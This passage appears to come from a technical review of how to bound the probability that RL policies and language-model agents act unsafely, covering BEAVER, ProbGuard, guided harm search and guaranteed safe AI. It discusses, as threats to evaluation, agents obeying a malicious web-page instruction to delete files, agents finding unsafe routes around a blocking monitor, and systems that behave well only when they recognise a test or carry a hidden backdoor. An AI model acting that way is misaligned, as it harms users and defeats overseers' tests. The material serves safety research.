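Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Even if every start passes, the lower bound on the probability of safety is only 0.829, so the unsafe probability could be as high as 17%. A tester who ran the policy 2,000 times for K steps and saw no failure could put the unsafe probability below 0.15% with 95% confidence. Counting failures is therefore much better for a policy that is already trained and easy to run. The conformal method's advantage is in training, where Ma and colleagues use an approximation of the margins to steer the policy towards safe, predictable behaviour.

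The proof of the formula also has a gap. It assumes that the margin holds with probability 1 − α from *every* start, but calibration guarantees this only on average over starts. If 5% of starts are in gusty wind and the predictions always fail there, the margin can still hold in more than 90% of runs overall. Subtracting α from the first bracket, instead of multiplying it by 1 − α, closes the gap. A run is safe if its start passes and it stays within its margins, so the probability of a safe run is at least the share of starts that pass minus α. The bound then falls from 0.829 to 0.826 if every start passes, and from 0.40 to 0.35 if half of them do.

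Ma and colleagues tested the method on seven control tasks: CartPole, lane following, a drone in two dimensions with two kinds of safety rule, a drone in three dimensions, a car that drives to a goal, and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They compared their policies with those from five other safe reinforcement learning algorithms. In CartPole, they could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds of simulated time), compared with about 20 steps for the best alternative.

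Ma and colleagues' policies had better guarantees than the alternatives in most of the tasks. Some of the other drone policies did about as well, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still. In HalfCheetah, two of the other algorithms earned more reward but had weaker guarantees. The comparison favours Ma and colleagues' policies because only those were trained to suit the verification method. A weak guarantee for another policy may simply mean that its behaviour is hard to predict.

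### What current tools can handle

Most verification tools consider only one step. They check whether a policy could pick an unsafe action in any state within a small region. In the table of methods that Marzari and colleagues compiled in July 2026, only three entries cover more than one step. The table is incomplete, since it omits policy predicate abstraction and Bacci and Parker's work, but it is right that mature software mostly covers a single step. Marzari and colleagues report that there are no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods, which makes these methods hard to compare.

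For single steps, tools that calculate approximate ranges, such as α,β-CROWN, scale better than exact solvers. Exact solvers are more useful for debugging because they return a specific state in which the policy goes wrong.

Some tools go further and map the states where a policy picks an unsafe action. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, an exact map took 6,352 seconds. A tool called PREMAP covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe states. RF-ProVe, which relies partly on sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. For CartPole and a simulated lunar lander, the approximate tools covered only about three quarters of the unsafe region. Because these maps are incomplete, a tester can't assume the policy is safe in the states they leave out.

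The safety of a policy with memory, such as a recurrent network, is harder to bound because each action depends on an internal state carried from step to step as well as on what the policy observes. Existing methods tend to include internal states that no real history could produce, which leads to false alarms and loose bounds. Recording only the internal states that appear in test runs could miss some that matter.

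Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are even harder to verify. Many verifiers rely on a network being piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, but a transformer's attention mechanism is not. Transformers also take histories of varying length as input. Marzari and colleagues' table has one entry for transformers, which covers robustness to small changes in a single input but not safety properties. They rate it as not ready for use on reinforcement learning policies.

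## Language models as policies

Some verifiers that analyse a network's weights can handle small transformers, but language models are far too large for them. A method that only queries the policy avoids this problem. To apply such a method to a language model, a tester has to decide what counts as a state and an action. If the model controls a taxi, the state can be a situation described in a prompt, and the action is the one named in the reply. If the model writes text, each token (a word or part of a word) can be an action, and the state is the text so far.

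### Replies as actions

Gross and colleagues treat each reply from a language model as one action. An encoder turns the state into a prompt that describes the situation, the rules and the permitted answers. A parser then extracts an action from the reply, or substitutes a default if it finds none. As with the blood-bank policy, the tool follows these actions to build only the reachable part of the model, and a model checker computes the exact probability of an unsafe outcome.

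Fixed random seeds are necessary because the tool queries each state only once. The prompt must also describe only the current state. If it included the earlier conversation, every history would be a separate state, and the number of states could grow without limit.

Fixing the seed can change the unsafe probability. Suppose in some state the model replies "wait" 99% of the time, which leads back to the same state, and "cross" 1% of the time, which causes an accident. If the model samples a new reply on each visit, it will eventually cause an accident. If the seed is fixed, it gives the same reply every time, so 99% of seeds produce a policy that never has an accident. Averaging over many seeds would then give a risk of 1% instead of 100%.

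Gross and colleagues tested five open models, all small enough to run on an ordinary computer, in three simple environments. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a frisbee and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the other two, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a stock trader must not go bankrupt. The last row of the table is for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

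| Policy | Taxi: no fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is misleading. Its policy could reach only 4 states, with 10 possible moves between them, which fits an agent that always answers "up" and slides along the top row forever. Such an agent avoids the holes without ever reaching the frisbee.

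The taxi results are also hard to compare. The prompt mentioned only the fuel and the petrol station, but the reinforcement learning policy had also learned to deliver passengers. In two states, DeepSeek's reply contained no valid action, so its result partly reflects the default action. Results from this method apply to the language model together with its prompt, parser and default action.

These models are far weaker than current ones, so we can infer little from the numbers about how safely a newer model would act. The running times are more informative. DeepSeek needed over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state, probably because it reasons at length before answering.

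### Tokens as actions

When each token is an action, the environment only adds the token to the text. All the randomness is in the policy, and the network outputs the probability of every possible next token, so the tester doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. The only difficulty is the number of possible texts, which is about 10¹⁵⁰ for texts of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. These texts form a tree without loops, because a text can only get longer, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

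Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the probability that a reply breaks a rule by exploring part of this tree. In the simplest case, a reply that has broken the rule stays in violation whatever comes next, as with a ban on certain words. The method works as follows:

1. Start with an empty reply, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unfinished reply and run the network once to get the probabilities of all next tokens.
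3. Sort the resulting texts into those that break the rule, those that are complete and comply, and those that are still unfinished.
4. Stop when every unfinished reply has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the tester chooses, or when the budget runs out. Otherwise return to step 2.

The optimistic bound is the total probability of the texts that break the rule, with every unfinished reply counted as compliant. The pessimistic bound counts every unfinished reply as a violation and adds their probability to that total.

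In an example from Suresh and colleagues, a model has to write a command that lists the files in a folder, and the rule forbids `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) and access to the password file. The first token is `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15, `rm` with 0.12, `chmod` with 0.05 and `cat` with 0.05, and the model ends the reply immediately with probability 0.03. The bounds develop like this if the tester sorts each text as soon as it appears:

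| Reply expanded | Violating | Compliant | Unfinished | Bounds on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.97 |
| `ls` | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| `ls -la` | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| `echo` | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| `echo ~` | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.34 |

The bounds are sound after every step because every possible reply is in one of the three groups or continues an unfinished text, and the probabilities of a text's continuations add up to the probability of the text. Expanding a text only moves probability out of the unfinished group, so the bounds never widen. The bounds need no confidence level because the tester knows the missing mass exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

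*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a similar tree as a Markov chain. It keeps only the most probable tokens and assigns the probability of the other tokens to a state called "unknown", which a run never leaves. Treating that state as safe gives an optimistic bound, and treating it as unsafe gives a pessimistic one.

Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that expands one text at a time can reach the tolerance ε with fewer network runs. But ε limits the probability of each unfinished text, not their total. In the example, the three unfinished texts each have a probability of 0.05 or 0.06, and together they leave a gap of 0.17. A real model can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, so the gap can stay wide even when ε is very small.

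### What BEAVER can decide

The ICLR 2026 version, *Beaver*, reports that its method gives bounds 6 to 8 times tighter than a baseline method's and finds 3 to 4 times as many high-risk prompts. The baseline samples complete replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. It is sound but slow, because repeated replies add nothing to the total.

The tightness figure comes from 100 maths problems, with up to 100 network runs per problem. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER bounded the average probability of a correct answer between 0.343 and 0.356, while the baseline gave 0.341 to 0.433. The figure for risky prompts comes from a test of whether models reveal private email addresses. In a later version of that test, with different prompts and up to 500 network runs per prompt, the two methods found almost the same number of risky prompts, although the baseline needed 13 times as many runs.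 Much of BEAVER's original advantage may therefore have come from the low limit on runs in the first test.

The later experiments also covered insecure code and toxic language. Suresh and colleagues used 300 prompts for each, allowed replies of up to 32 tokens, and set a budget of 2,500 network runs per prompt. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was certainly above 10%, and safe if it was certainly below.

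| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The prompts included instructions designed to make the models misbehave, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. BEAVER can give definite answers for models with up to 70 billion parameters, in about two minutes per prompt, but it left 40% to 54% of the code prompts undecided. For Qwen3-4B, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap on the code prompts from 0.39 to 0.15 but took 28 times as many network runs.

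A tester who accepts a small chance of error can do better than the baseline by counting violations in sampled replies and computing a Clopper-Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, 29 replies without a violation show that the probability of a violation is below 10%. With 32 tokens per reply, that takes at most 928 network runs, while BEAVER used about 1,100 per code prompt on average. Counting also scales better to long replies, because doubling the length squares the number of possible texts but only doubles the network runs per sample.

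BEAVER's main advantage is that its bounds have no error probability. A tester who instead used bounds with 95% confidence for each of 300 prompts would have to accept up to 15 wrong verdicts on average. In practice, BEAVER isn't perfectly repeatable, because the software that runs the network returns slightly different probabilities each time. When Suresh and colleagues repeated their analysis, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed.

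The bounds also depend on how the operator samples from the model. The main tests used the network's original probabilities. Many operators lower the "temperature", which makes likely tokens more likely, and drop the least likely tokens. Under one such setting, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the average gap fell from 0.25 to 0.01. An operator can therefore make a model much easier to verify by restricting how it is sampled, but the result holds only for that setting.

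Each verdict covers a single prompt. To estimate the share of risky prompts in a whole population, Suresh and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random and applied a Clopper-Pearson interval to the number judged risky. For Llama-3.3-70B, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the code prompts in that population were risky.

They used sampling in a similar way for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is far too long to explore as a tree, so they sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of 10 prompts and bounded only the answer that followed. When the reasoning contained code that passed the security check, the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another, so checking the reasoning alone would have missed the risk. In the cases they inspected, the drafted code had stopped before the dangerous line.

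### Searching for rare harmful replies

BEAVER expands the most probable texts first, so it is unlikely to find a harmful reply whose probability is one in a million. Sampling is unlikely to find one either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson for the upper bound on the probability of harm and a guided search of the tree for the lower bound.

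To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt and average the network's internal activity over each group. The difference between the two averages gives a "harmful direction". The search favours fairly probable unfinished texts for which the network's activity points in this direction. When it finds a harmful text, it adds that text's exact probability to the lower bound.

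The lower bound is certain and needs no confidence level, because it is a sum of the exact probabilities of different harmful texts. If the harmful direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer of these texts and the bound is lower, but still correct. Each text must be counted only once, but the published pseudocode for the second half of the search doesn't remove a text after counting it, so a programmer has to add that step.

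Nazeri and colleagues gave each method a budget of 1,000 tokens. These results are for temperature 1, with the search limited to the 10 likeliest tokens at each step:

| Model and topic of the prompt | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 · 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hacking Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.092 | 7.9 · 10⁻¹⁰ |
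| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0 to 0.102 | 1.8 · 10⁻⁸ |

Sampling found no harmful replies in any of these tests, so its lower bound was always 0. The size of the search's bound is more useful than the fact that it is above 0, which is unsurprising because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability. If a million people sent the second prompt, the expected number of harmful replies would be at least 0.43. The search also returns the harmful replies, which developers can use for retraining. In one test it found an unlikely token that consistently led the model to give harmful answers.

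The lower bounds add little for someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The true probability for the second prompt could be one in a million or one in twenty. Only a tighter upper bound can rule out the higher figure, and that requires more samples, since 1,000 tokens yielded only about 12 complete replies from Phi-4 and 70 from Llama. The definition of harm was also crude, since the first three tests counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even alongside a warning.

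Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this search on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER identified 47 toxicity prompts as risky and the search identified 20. But they tested whether the probability of a violation exceeded 10%, whereas the search is designed for much rarer events.

### Agents with tools and long histories

An agent that browses the web or edits files also receives text from outside. The tree then has to branch on everything a web page or program might return, and nobody knows how likely each result is. A single task can also run to many thousands of tokens. Some researchers therefore describe the agent's situation with a few facts instead of modelling the text.

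Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a Markov chain over such descriptions from recorded runs (traces):

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The answers define the state.
2. The tool counts how often the recorded runs moved from each state to each other state.
3. It adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible, then converts the counts to probabilities.
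4. While the agent is working, a model checker calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the tool adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent.

The extra 1 in step 3 prevents unseen moves from getting a probability of zero, but it doesn't produce a sound bound. If a state has four possible next states and one of them never occurs in 20 visits, the estimated probability of that next state is 1/24, or about 4%. The zero-failure bound allows a probability of up to 14%.

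Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the number of samples that would guarantee a chosen precision. This number is proportional to the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow in the final result. In their driving tests the factor was at least 10⁷, which multiplies the required number of samples by at least 10¹⁴. They recorded 30 runs per driving scenario and acknowledge that this is far too few to certify anything.

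The tool still gave useful warnings. In seven scenarios with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, it predicted every violation between 0.01 and 39 seconds in advance, depending on the scenario and the threshold. For household agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agents reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but they completed fewer tasks than with warnings. These results are measured improvements and don't bound what the agents might do next.

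Compressing a history into a few facts need not distort the estimate of overall risk. If all recorded runs start in the same state and continue to the end, a Markov chain built from the raw counts of moves between states always reproduces the observed failure rate, because it preserves the average number of times that runs make each move. For the same reason, the chain provides no information about overall risk beyond that rate. The tester could instead count the failed runs directly and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around the result.

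The chain also estimates the risk at every state along the way, but the lost history can make these estimates wrong. Suppose that in 10 of 100 runs, an agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and deletes the user's files on its next step. In the other 90 runs, it works for ten steps and finishes safely. If the state records only "working", the chain correctly gives a 10% risk from the start. But it also gives 10% to an agent that has just read the malicious page, whose risk is 100%, and to one that has read nothing suspicious, whose risk is 0, so no threshold on the estimated risk can separate the two.

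The chain's timing is also wrong. Only 10 of the 910 recorded moves from "working" lead to a failure, so the chain's estimated risk of failing on the first step is 1.1%, while the true risk is 10%. A bound for a fixed number of steps could therefore be far too low, even with unlimited data.

Adding the condition "has read a malicious page" would fix both problems, but somebody has to think of it, and the tool has to be able to detect it. Each new condition can also double the number of states. Twenty conditions allow about a million, most of which would never appear in a few dozen runs.

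Warnings also change how the agent behaves, so a chain learned from runs without them no longer describes its behavior. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. The agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. This is a single study, but it shows why a risk estimated for separate actions may not hold for a whole task. The survey also reports that current monitoring methods give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

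### The cost of sampling

Complete runs avoid the problem of choosing a state, since the tester only needs to see whether each run ends in a failure. But they can be very slow with a language model. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, using a well-known simulation of segregation in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them. A language model with 4 billion parameters judged the neighbours of one agent, while the others, around 300, followed the original rule.

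The statistical analysis needed 20 simulations with or without the language model, and the results were indistinguishable. The analysis took about 2 seconds without the model and 8,917 seconds with it, because each simulation called the model 61 times at about 7.3 seconds per call. At that speed, the 300 clean runs needed for a 1% bound would take 37 hours, and a 0.1% bound would take over two weeks.

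Running many simulations at once would reduce these times a lot. Suresh and colleagues, for example, needed about 133 seconds to analyse one code prompt, but by processing 32 at a time they averaged one every 4.7 seconds. The amount of computation stays the same, so very small bounds still require a lot of it.

A smaller model is not always an option. Blando and colleagues also tried versions with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, which sometimes misjudged the neighbours or got stuck before finishing their reply. A tester should count such runs as failures, because leaving them out could make the policy look safer than it is.

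## What must be assumed, and what no sample can show

In the three-state example, the unsafe probability of 0.19 is exact for the model, but the real system may differ. Every other bound also depends on assumptions about the policy, the environment or the test. The confidence level accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample. If an assumption is false, the bound can be wrong however large the sample is.

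### The state contains everything that matters

Any bound calculated from known or estimated transition probabilities depends on the Markov assumption. Counting failures in complete runs doesn't require that assumption.

In the earlier example, a disaster requires three faults in a row, each with probability 1%, and 10,000 samples of each stage gave a bound of about two in a million. If all three faults are caused by a bad power supply that affects 1% of runs, a tester who samples each stage separately still sees each fault 1% of the time and calculates the same bound. But in real runs the faults occur together, so the disaster has a probability of 1%, about 5,000 times the bound. The state should have included the condition of the power supply.

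*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the same kind of calculation for a car with several sensors. If two detectors each fail at most once in n cases, and they fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Fog that blinds both detectors would invalidate this bound, because their failures would no longer be independent.

A tester can partly check the assumption by seeing whether a second fault is more common after a first, or by comparing the calculated risk with the failure rate in complete runs. In the power supply example, 1,000 complete runs would produce about ten disasters and expose the mistake. The first check works only for parts of the past that somebody recorded. This is a serious limit for language-model agents, because a tester has to compress their long histories into a few facts. The second check would need more than a million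 runs to confirm a risk of two in a million.

### The policy and the environment stay the same

Every bound on future behaviour needs this assumption, including the exact ones. Retraining changes the policy, but the environment can also change in response to the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver having to intervene probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, as long as it drives in the same conditions. (The zero-failure bound gives only 63% confidence in that figure. At 95% confidence, the limit is three per million miles.) But other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and the estimate might then no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues think testers should expect such changes, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

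A tester can allow for a limited change. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is certain to be safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. Finding a value for ε is difficult because past data only show how wrong the model has been so far.

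Monitoring can reveal a change after it has happened, though perhaps not quickly. If a policy's failure probability rises from zero to 1%, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Other signs, such as unusual sensor readings, may give an earlier warning.

### The samples are independent

The Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding bounds both require independent runs. Suppose a tester records 300 clean runs of a drone, 30 on each of ten days, and the weather determines whether the drone fails. All the runs on one day then have the same result, so the tester has only ten independent samples, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. A drone that fails on one day in five has an 11% chance of passing on all ten days, and the tester would then report that its failure probability is below 1% when it is 20%.

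In a simulator, the tester can usually make the runs independent by drawing new random numbers for each one. Outdoors, they can spread the runs over many days and check whether failures cluster. This check needs some failures, so a record with none, which gives the lowest bound on the failure rate, provides no evidence of independence. Even with independent runs, a tester who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a method that allows for repeated checking.

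### The labels on unsafe states are correct

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a labelling function to link a model to a requirement. The function lists the statements that are true in each state, such as "the pole is upright". Every method covered so far bounds the probability of reaching a state labelled "unsafe", and that bound is useful only if the label matches real harm.

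If a detector catches at least half of all failures, the tester can double the bound, so 300 runs without an alarm give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. No such correction is possible if the detector misses an entire kind of failure. A filter that looks for three listed terms, like the one in Nazeri and colleagues' first tests, will never catch a harmful reply that avoids those terms. For some requirements, it's hard even to say what the label should be. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world.

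People can test the labels by inspecting a random sample of the runs that the detector called safe. If they inspect 300 and find no missed failure, with 95% confidence at most 1% of such runs are mislabelled. Together with the 1% bound from the detector, this limits the unsafe probability to 2%, at 90% confidence. To support a bound of one in a million, people would have to inspect about three million runs, and they would still miss any harm they didn't recognise.

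### The policy behaves the same in use as in the test

Suppose the policy in the three-state example plays f in s2 when tested but e when in use. The tester queries all three states and calculates an unsafe probability of exactly 0.19, but the probability in use is 0.23. The two differ because the policy's choice depends on whether it is being tested, which the state doesn't record.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons why an AI system might behave well in tests but not in ordinary use. It might recognise a test by features that don't occur in ordinary use, and behave well only when it sees them. Somebody might also have built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, and cryptographic methods can make it very hard to find. If the trigger is a ten-digit code, a million tests with random codes have a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it, but an attacker who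 knows the code needs one attempt. Ordinary users can cause a similar problem by searching for weaknesses. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

A tester can make sure that the operator runs the same version of the policy, and can use recorded real inputs to make tests harder to recognise. Neither step proves that the policy will behave the same way in use as in testing. For a small network, a verifier can analyse every input in a region. Another option is to ignore the policy's observed behaviour and assume it always makes the worst available choice, which gives a bound of 0.5 in the example.

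### Certifying that a policy reaches its goal

Even if all five assumptions hold, samples can't settle some questions. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla study a tester who wants to show that a fixed policy reaches a goal with probability 1. The tester can sample transitions but doesn't know their probabilities.

If the probabilities were known, the tester could use a certificate called a ranking supermartingale. It assigns each state s a rank V(s), which is never negative. For some fixed number c above zero, every state outside the goal must satisfy

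V(s) ≥ (average rank of the next state) + c.

The rank therefore falls by at least c per step on average, which proves that the policy reaches the goal with probability 1. The sum of the rank and c times the number of steps taken so far is never negative and never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this sum ever reaches a value λ is at most V(s)/λ, where s is the starting state. In a run that never reaches the goal, the sum grows past every λ, so the probability of such a run is at most V(s)/λ for every λ and must be zero.

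In a finite MDP, a certificate exists exactly when the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The expected number of steps to the goal then works as a rank, with c = 1.

An MDP with three states is enough to show the difficulty with samples. The policy moves from q0 to q1. From q1, it moves to the goal, q2, with probability ε and otherwise stays at q1. If ε is 0.001, the expected number of steps to the goal is 1,001 from q0 and 1,000 from q1, and these values, used as ranks, form a valid certificate. If ε is zero, the policy never reaches the goal and no certificate exists.

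Until the tester sees a move from q1 to q2, the samples look the same in both cases. The number of samples needed from q1 follows from the same formula as for a policy's rare actions, with ε in place of q:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

At 95% confidence, this is 2,995 samples for ε = 0.001 and about three million for ε = 0.000001. The tester doesn't know ε, so no number of samples chosen in advance is always enough. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can guarantee a correct certificate if its number of samples depends only on the confidence level and the numbers of states and actions.

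Checking someone else's certificate is no easier. Ranks of 1,001, 1,000 and 0 are valid for the three-state MDP if ε is positive, however small, and invalid if ε is zero.

### What a minimum transition probability adds

Samples can provide a statistical guarantee if the tester knows p_min, a lower limit on nonzero transition probabilities. With p_min = 0.001, 2,995 samples give at least a 95% chance of seeing the move to the goal, if that move exists.

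To get a certificate in general, Akshay and colleagues estimate all the transition probabilities and define each state's rank as its expected number of steps to the goal in the estimated model. Let B be the largest rank and η the sum of all the errors in the estimated probabilities. The errors can change the average next rank by at most Bη. On average, the rank falls by 1 per step in the estimated model, so it still falls in the real environment if Bη is below 1.

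The value of p_min limits how large B can be. Let D be the number of moves on the shortest path to the goal from the state furthest away. From any state, the policy reaches the goal within D steps with probability at least p_minᴰ, so the expected number of steps is at most D/p_minᴰ. Once errors in the estimated model are allowed for, the method works if η is below (p_min/2)ᴰ/D. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the errors may add up to at most about six in a hundred million, and keeping them that small would take an enormous number of samples. The tester doesn't know D either, and may have to assume that it is one less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether such precision is necessary.

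They tried the condition on seven small models, changing the probabilities slightly to imitate estimation errors. These are five of the results:

| Model | Total error, η | Largest expected number of steps, B | Guaranteed fall in rank, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward moves 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Cycle, one forward move 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
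| Cycle, all forward moves 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Three-by-three grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

A certificate is valid if the actual fall in average rank is above zero in every state outside the goal. The condition on error size failed in three of the seven models, but the certificate was valid in all of them, so the condition is conservative. But the tests used only one set of errors per model, and in the first row a different error of the same size could have made the certificate invalid. Moving 0.0083 of probability from the goal, which has rank 0, to the state with rank 200 raises the average next rank by 1.66, which is more than the fall of 1.

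A tester who only wants to know whether the policy reaches the goal may not need a certificate. If they have a complete list of states and have seen a series of moves from each one to the goal, the policy reaches it with probability 1, whatever the moves' probabilities are. The tester needs the extreme precision only to calculate valid ranks.

### The same problem for safety

A robot that waits in one state and fails with probability ε at each step is certain to fail eventually, unless ε is zero, in which case it never fails. As with reaching a goal, the answer depends entirely on whether a rare transition exists. Seeing that transition once proves that a policy can reach a goal, but for safety it proves that the policy can fail, and no number of samples without a failure proves that it can't.

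Yang and colleagues found the same limit for learning. They imagine two environments in which one action occasionally leads to a goal and the other occasionally leads to a trap, but the actions are swapped in the second environment. A learner that has seen neither transition can only guess which action is better, whether its task is to reach the goal eventually or to avoid the trap forever. More generally, they prove that a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from finitely many samples only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run meets the requirement.

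A step limit helps because a small error in ε then causes only a small error in the unsafe probability. Suppose a tester has watched the waiting robot for n steps without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, ε is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), so the probability of a failure within the next H steps is at most

1 − δ^(H/n).

After a million clean steps, this gives a bound of 0.3% for the next 1,000 steps at 95% confidence, and it doesn't require knowing p_min. The bound rises to 95% for the next million steps and approaches 100% as H grows further.

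A system that has to run indefinitely can still use such bounds if somebody renews them or shuts the system down when they expire. This limits the risk in each period but not over the system's lifetime. If every period carries a risk of 0.3%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 periods is 26%.

### Where p_min comes from

If p_min is known, a tester can bound the unsafe probability without a step limit. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015), Daca, Henzinger and colleagues watch each run until it keeps returning to the same small set of states. If the set has an exit, the run takes it with probability at least p_min on each visit to the state with the exit, so the chance of missing it on k visits is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. With p_min = 0.01, the tester can be 99% confident that the run will never leave after about 500 visits to each state. If the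 set contains no unsafe state, the tester can then end the run and count it as safe.

A run may appear to be stuck several times before it really is, so Daca and colleagues require more visits each time a new set appears. Their method works without knowing how many states there are. An earlier method that used p_min required that number, and the length of its runs grew exponentially with it. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) extends the idea to MDPs, where the tester has to sample every state and action in the set at least ln δ / ln(1 − p_min) times.

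Daca and colleagues consider p_min easy to find in many realistic cases. For example, chemists often know limits on reaction rates, and if a model is written as a program, you can read the smallest probability from the code. It's much less clear where a trustworthy number would come from for a car or a hospital.

Setting p_min too high can lead a tester to declare an unsafe robot safe. Suppose a tester assumes p_min = 0.001 for the waiting robot, but the robot really fails with probability 0.00001 per step. After 2,995 clean steps, the tester declares with 95% confidence that the robot will never fail. A sample of that size misses the failure 97% of the time, and the robot is certain to fail eventually. Data can show that p_min is too high if a rarer transition turns up often enough to measure, but they can't show that it is low enough, because an even rarer transition may not have appeared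 in the sample.

### The dispute over modelling the real world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees from small models to powerful AI systems. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a limit on the probability of breaking the specification. In the terms used so far, these are the MDP, the unsafe states with a threshold, and the calculation of the bound.

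In many versions, a gatekeeper between the AI and the world allows only actions that pass the verifier. In the three-state example, a gatekeeper that blocked b and e would keep the unsafe probability at or below 0.19 whatever the policy did. This guarantee would not require trusting or testing the policy, but it would depend entirely on the model.

Proponents argue that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of a model that can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Where people can't predict something, the model can allow a set of possibilities and the verifier can assume the worst one, as the adversary does in an interval MDP. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour this way. Ignorance then makes the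 bound looser but not wrong. If the bound is too loose, the gatekeeper withholds approval, and the result is a missed useful action rather than a disaster.

Critics doubt that such a model can be both sound and useful. A model that is sound about the open world has to allow for so many possibilities that the worst case is bad for almost any action. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, wrote in a comment on Ammann's reply that it was "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. For example, before approving a program, the gatekeeper has to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole. If the model can't make that distinction, a more cautious gatekeeper will just block both.

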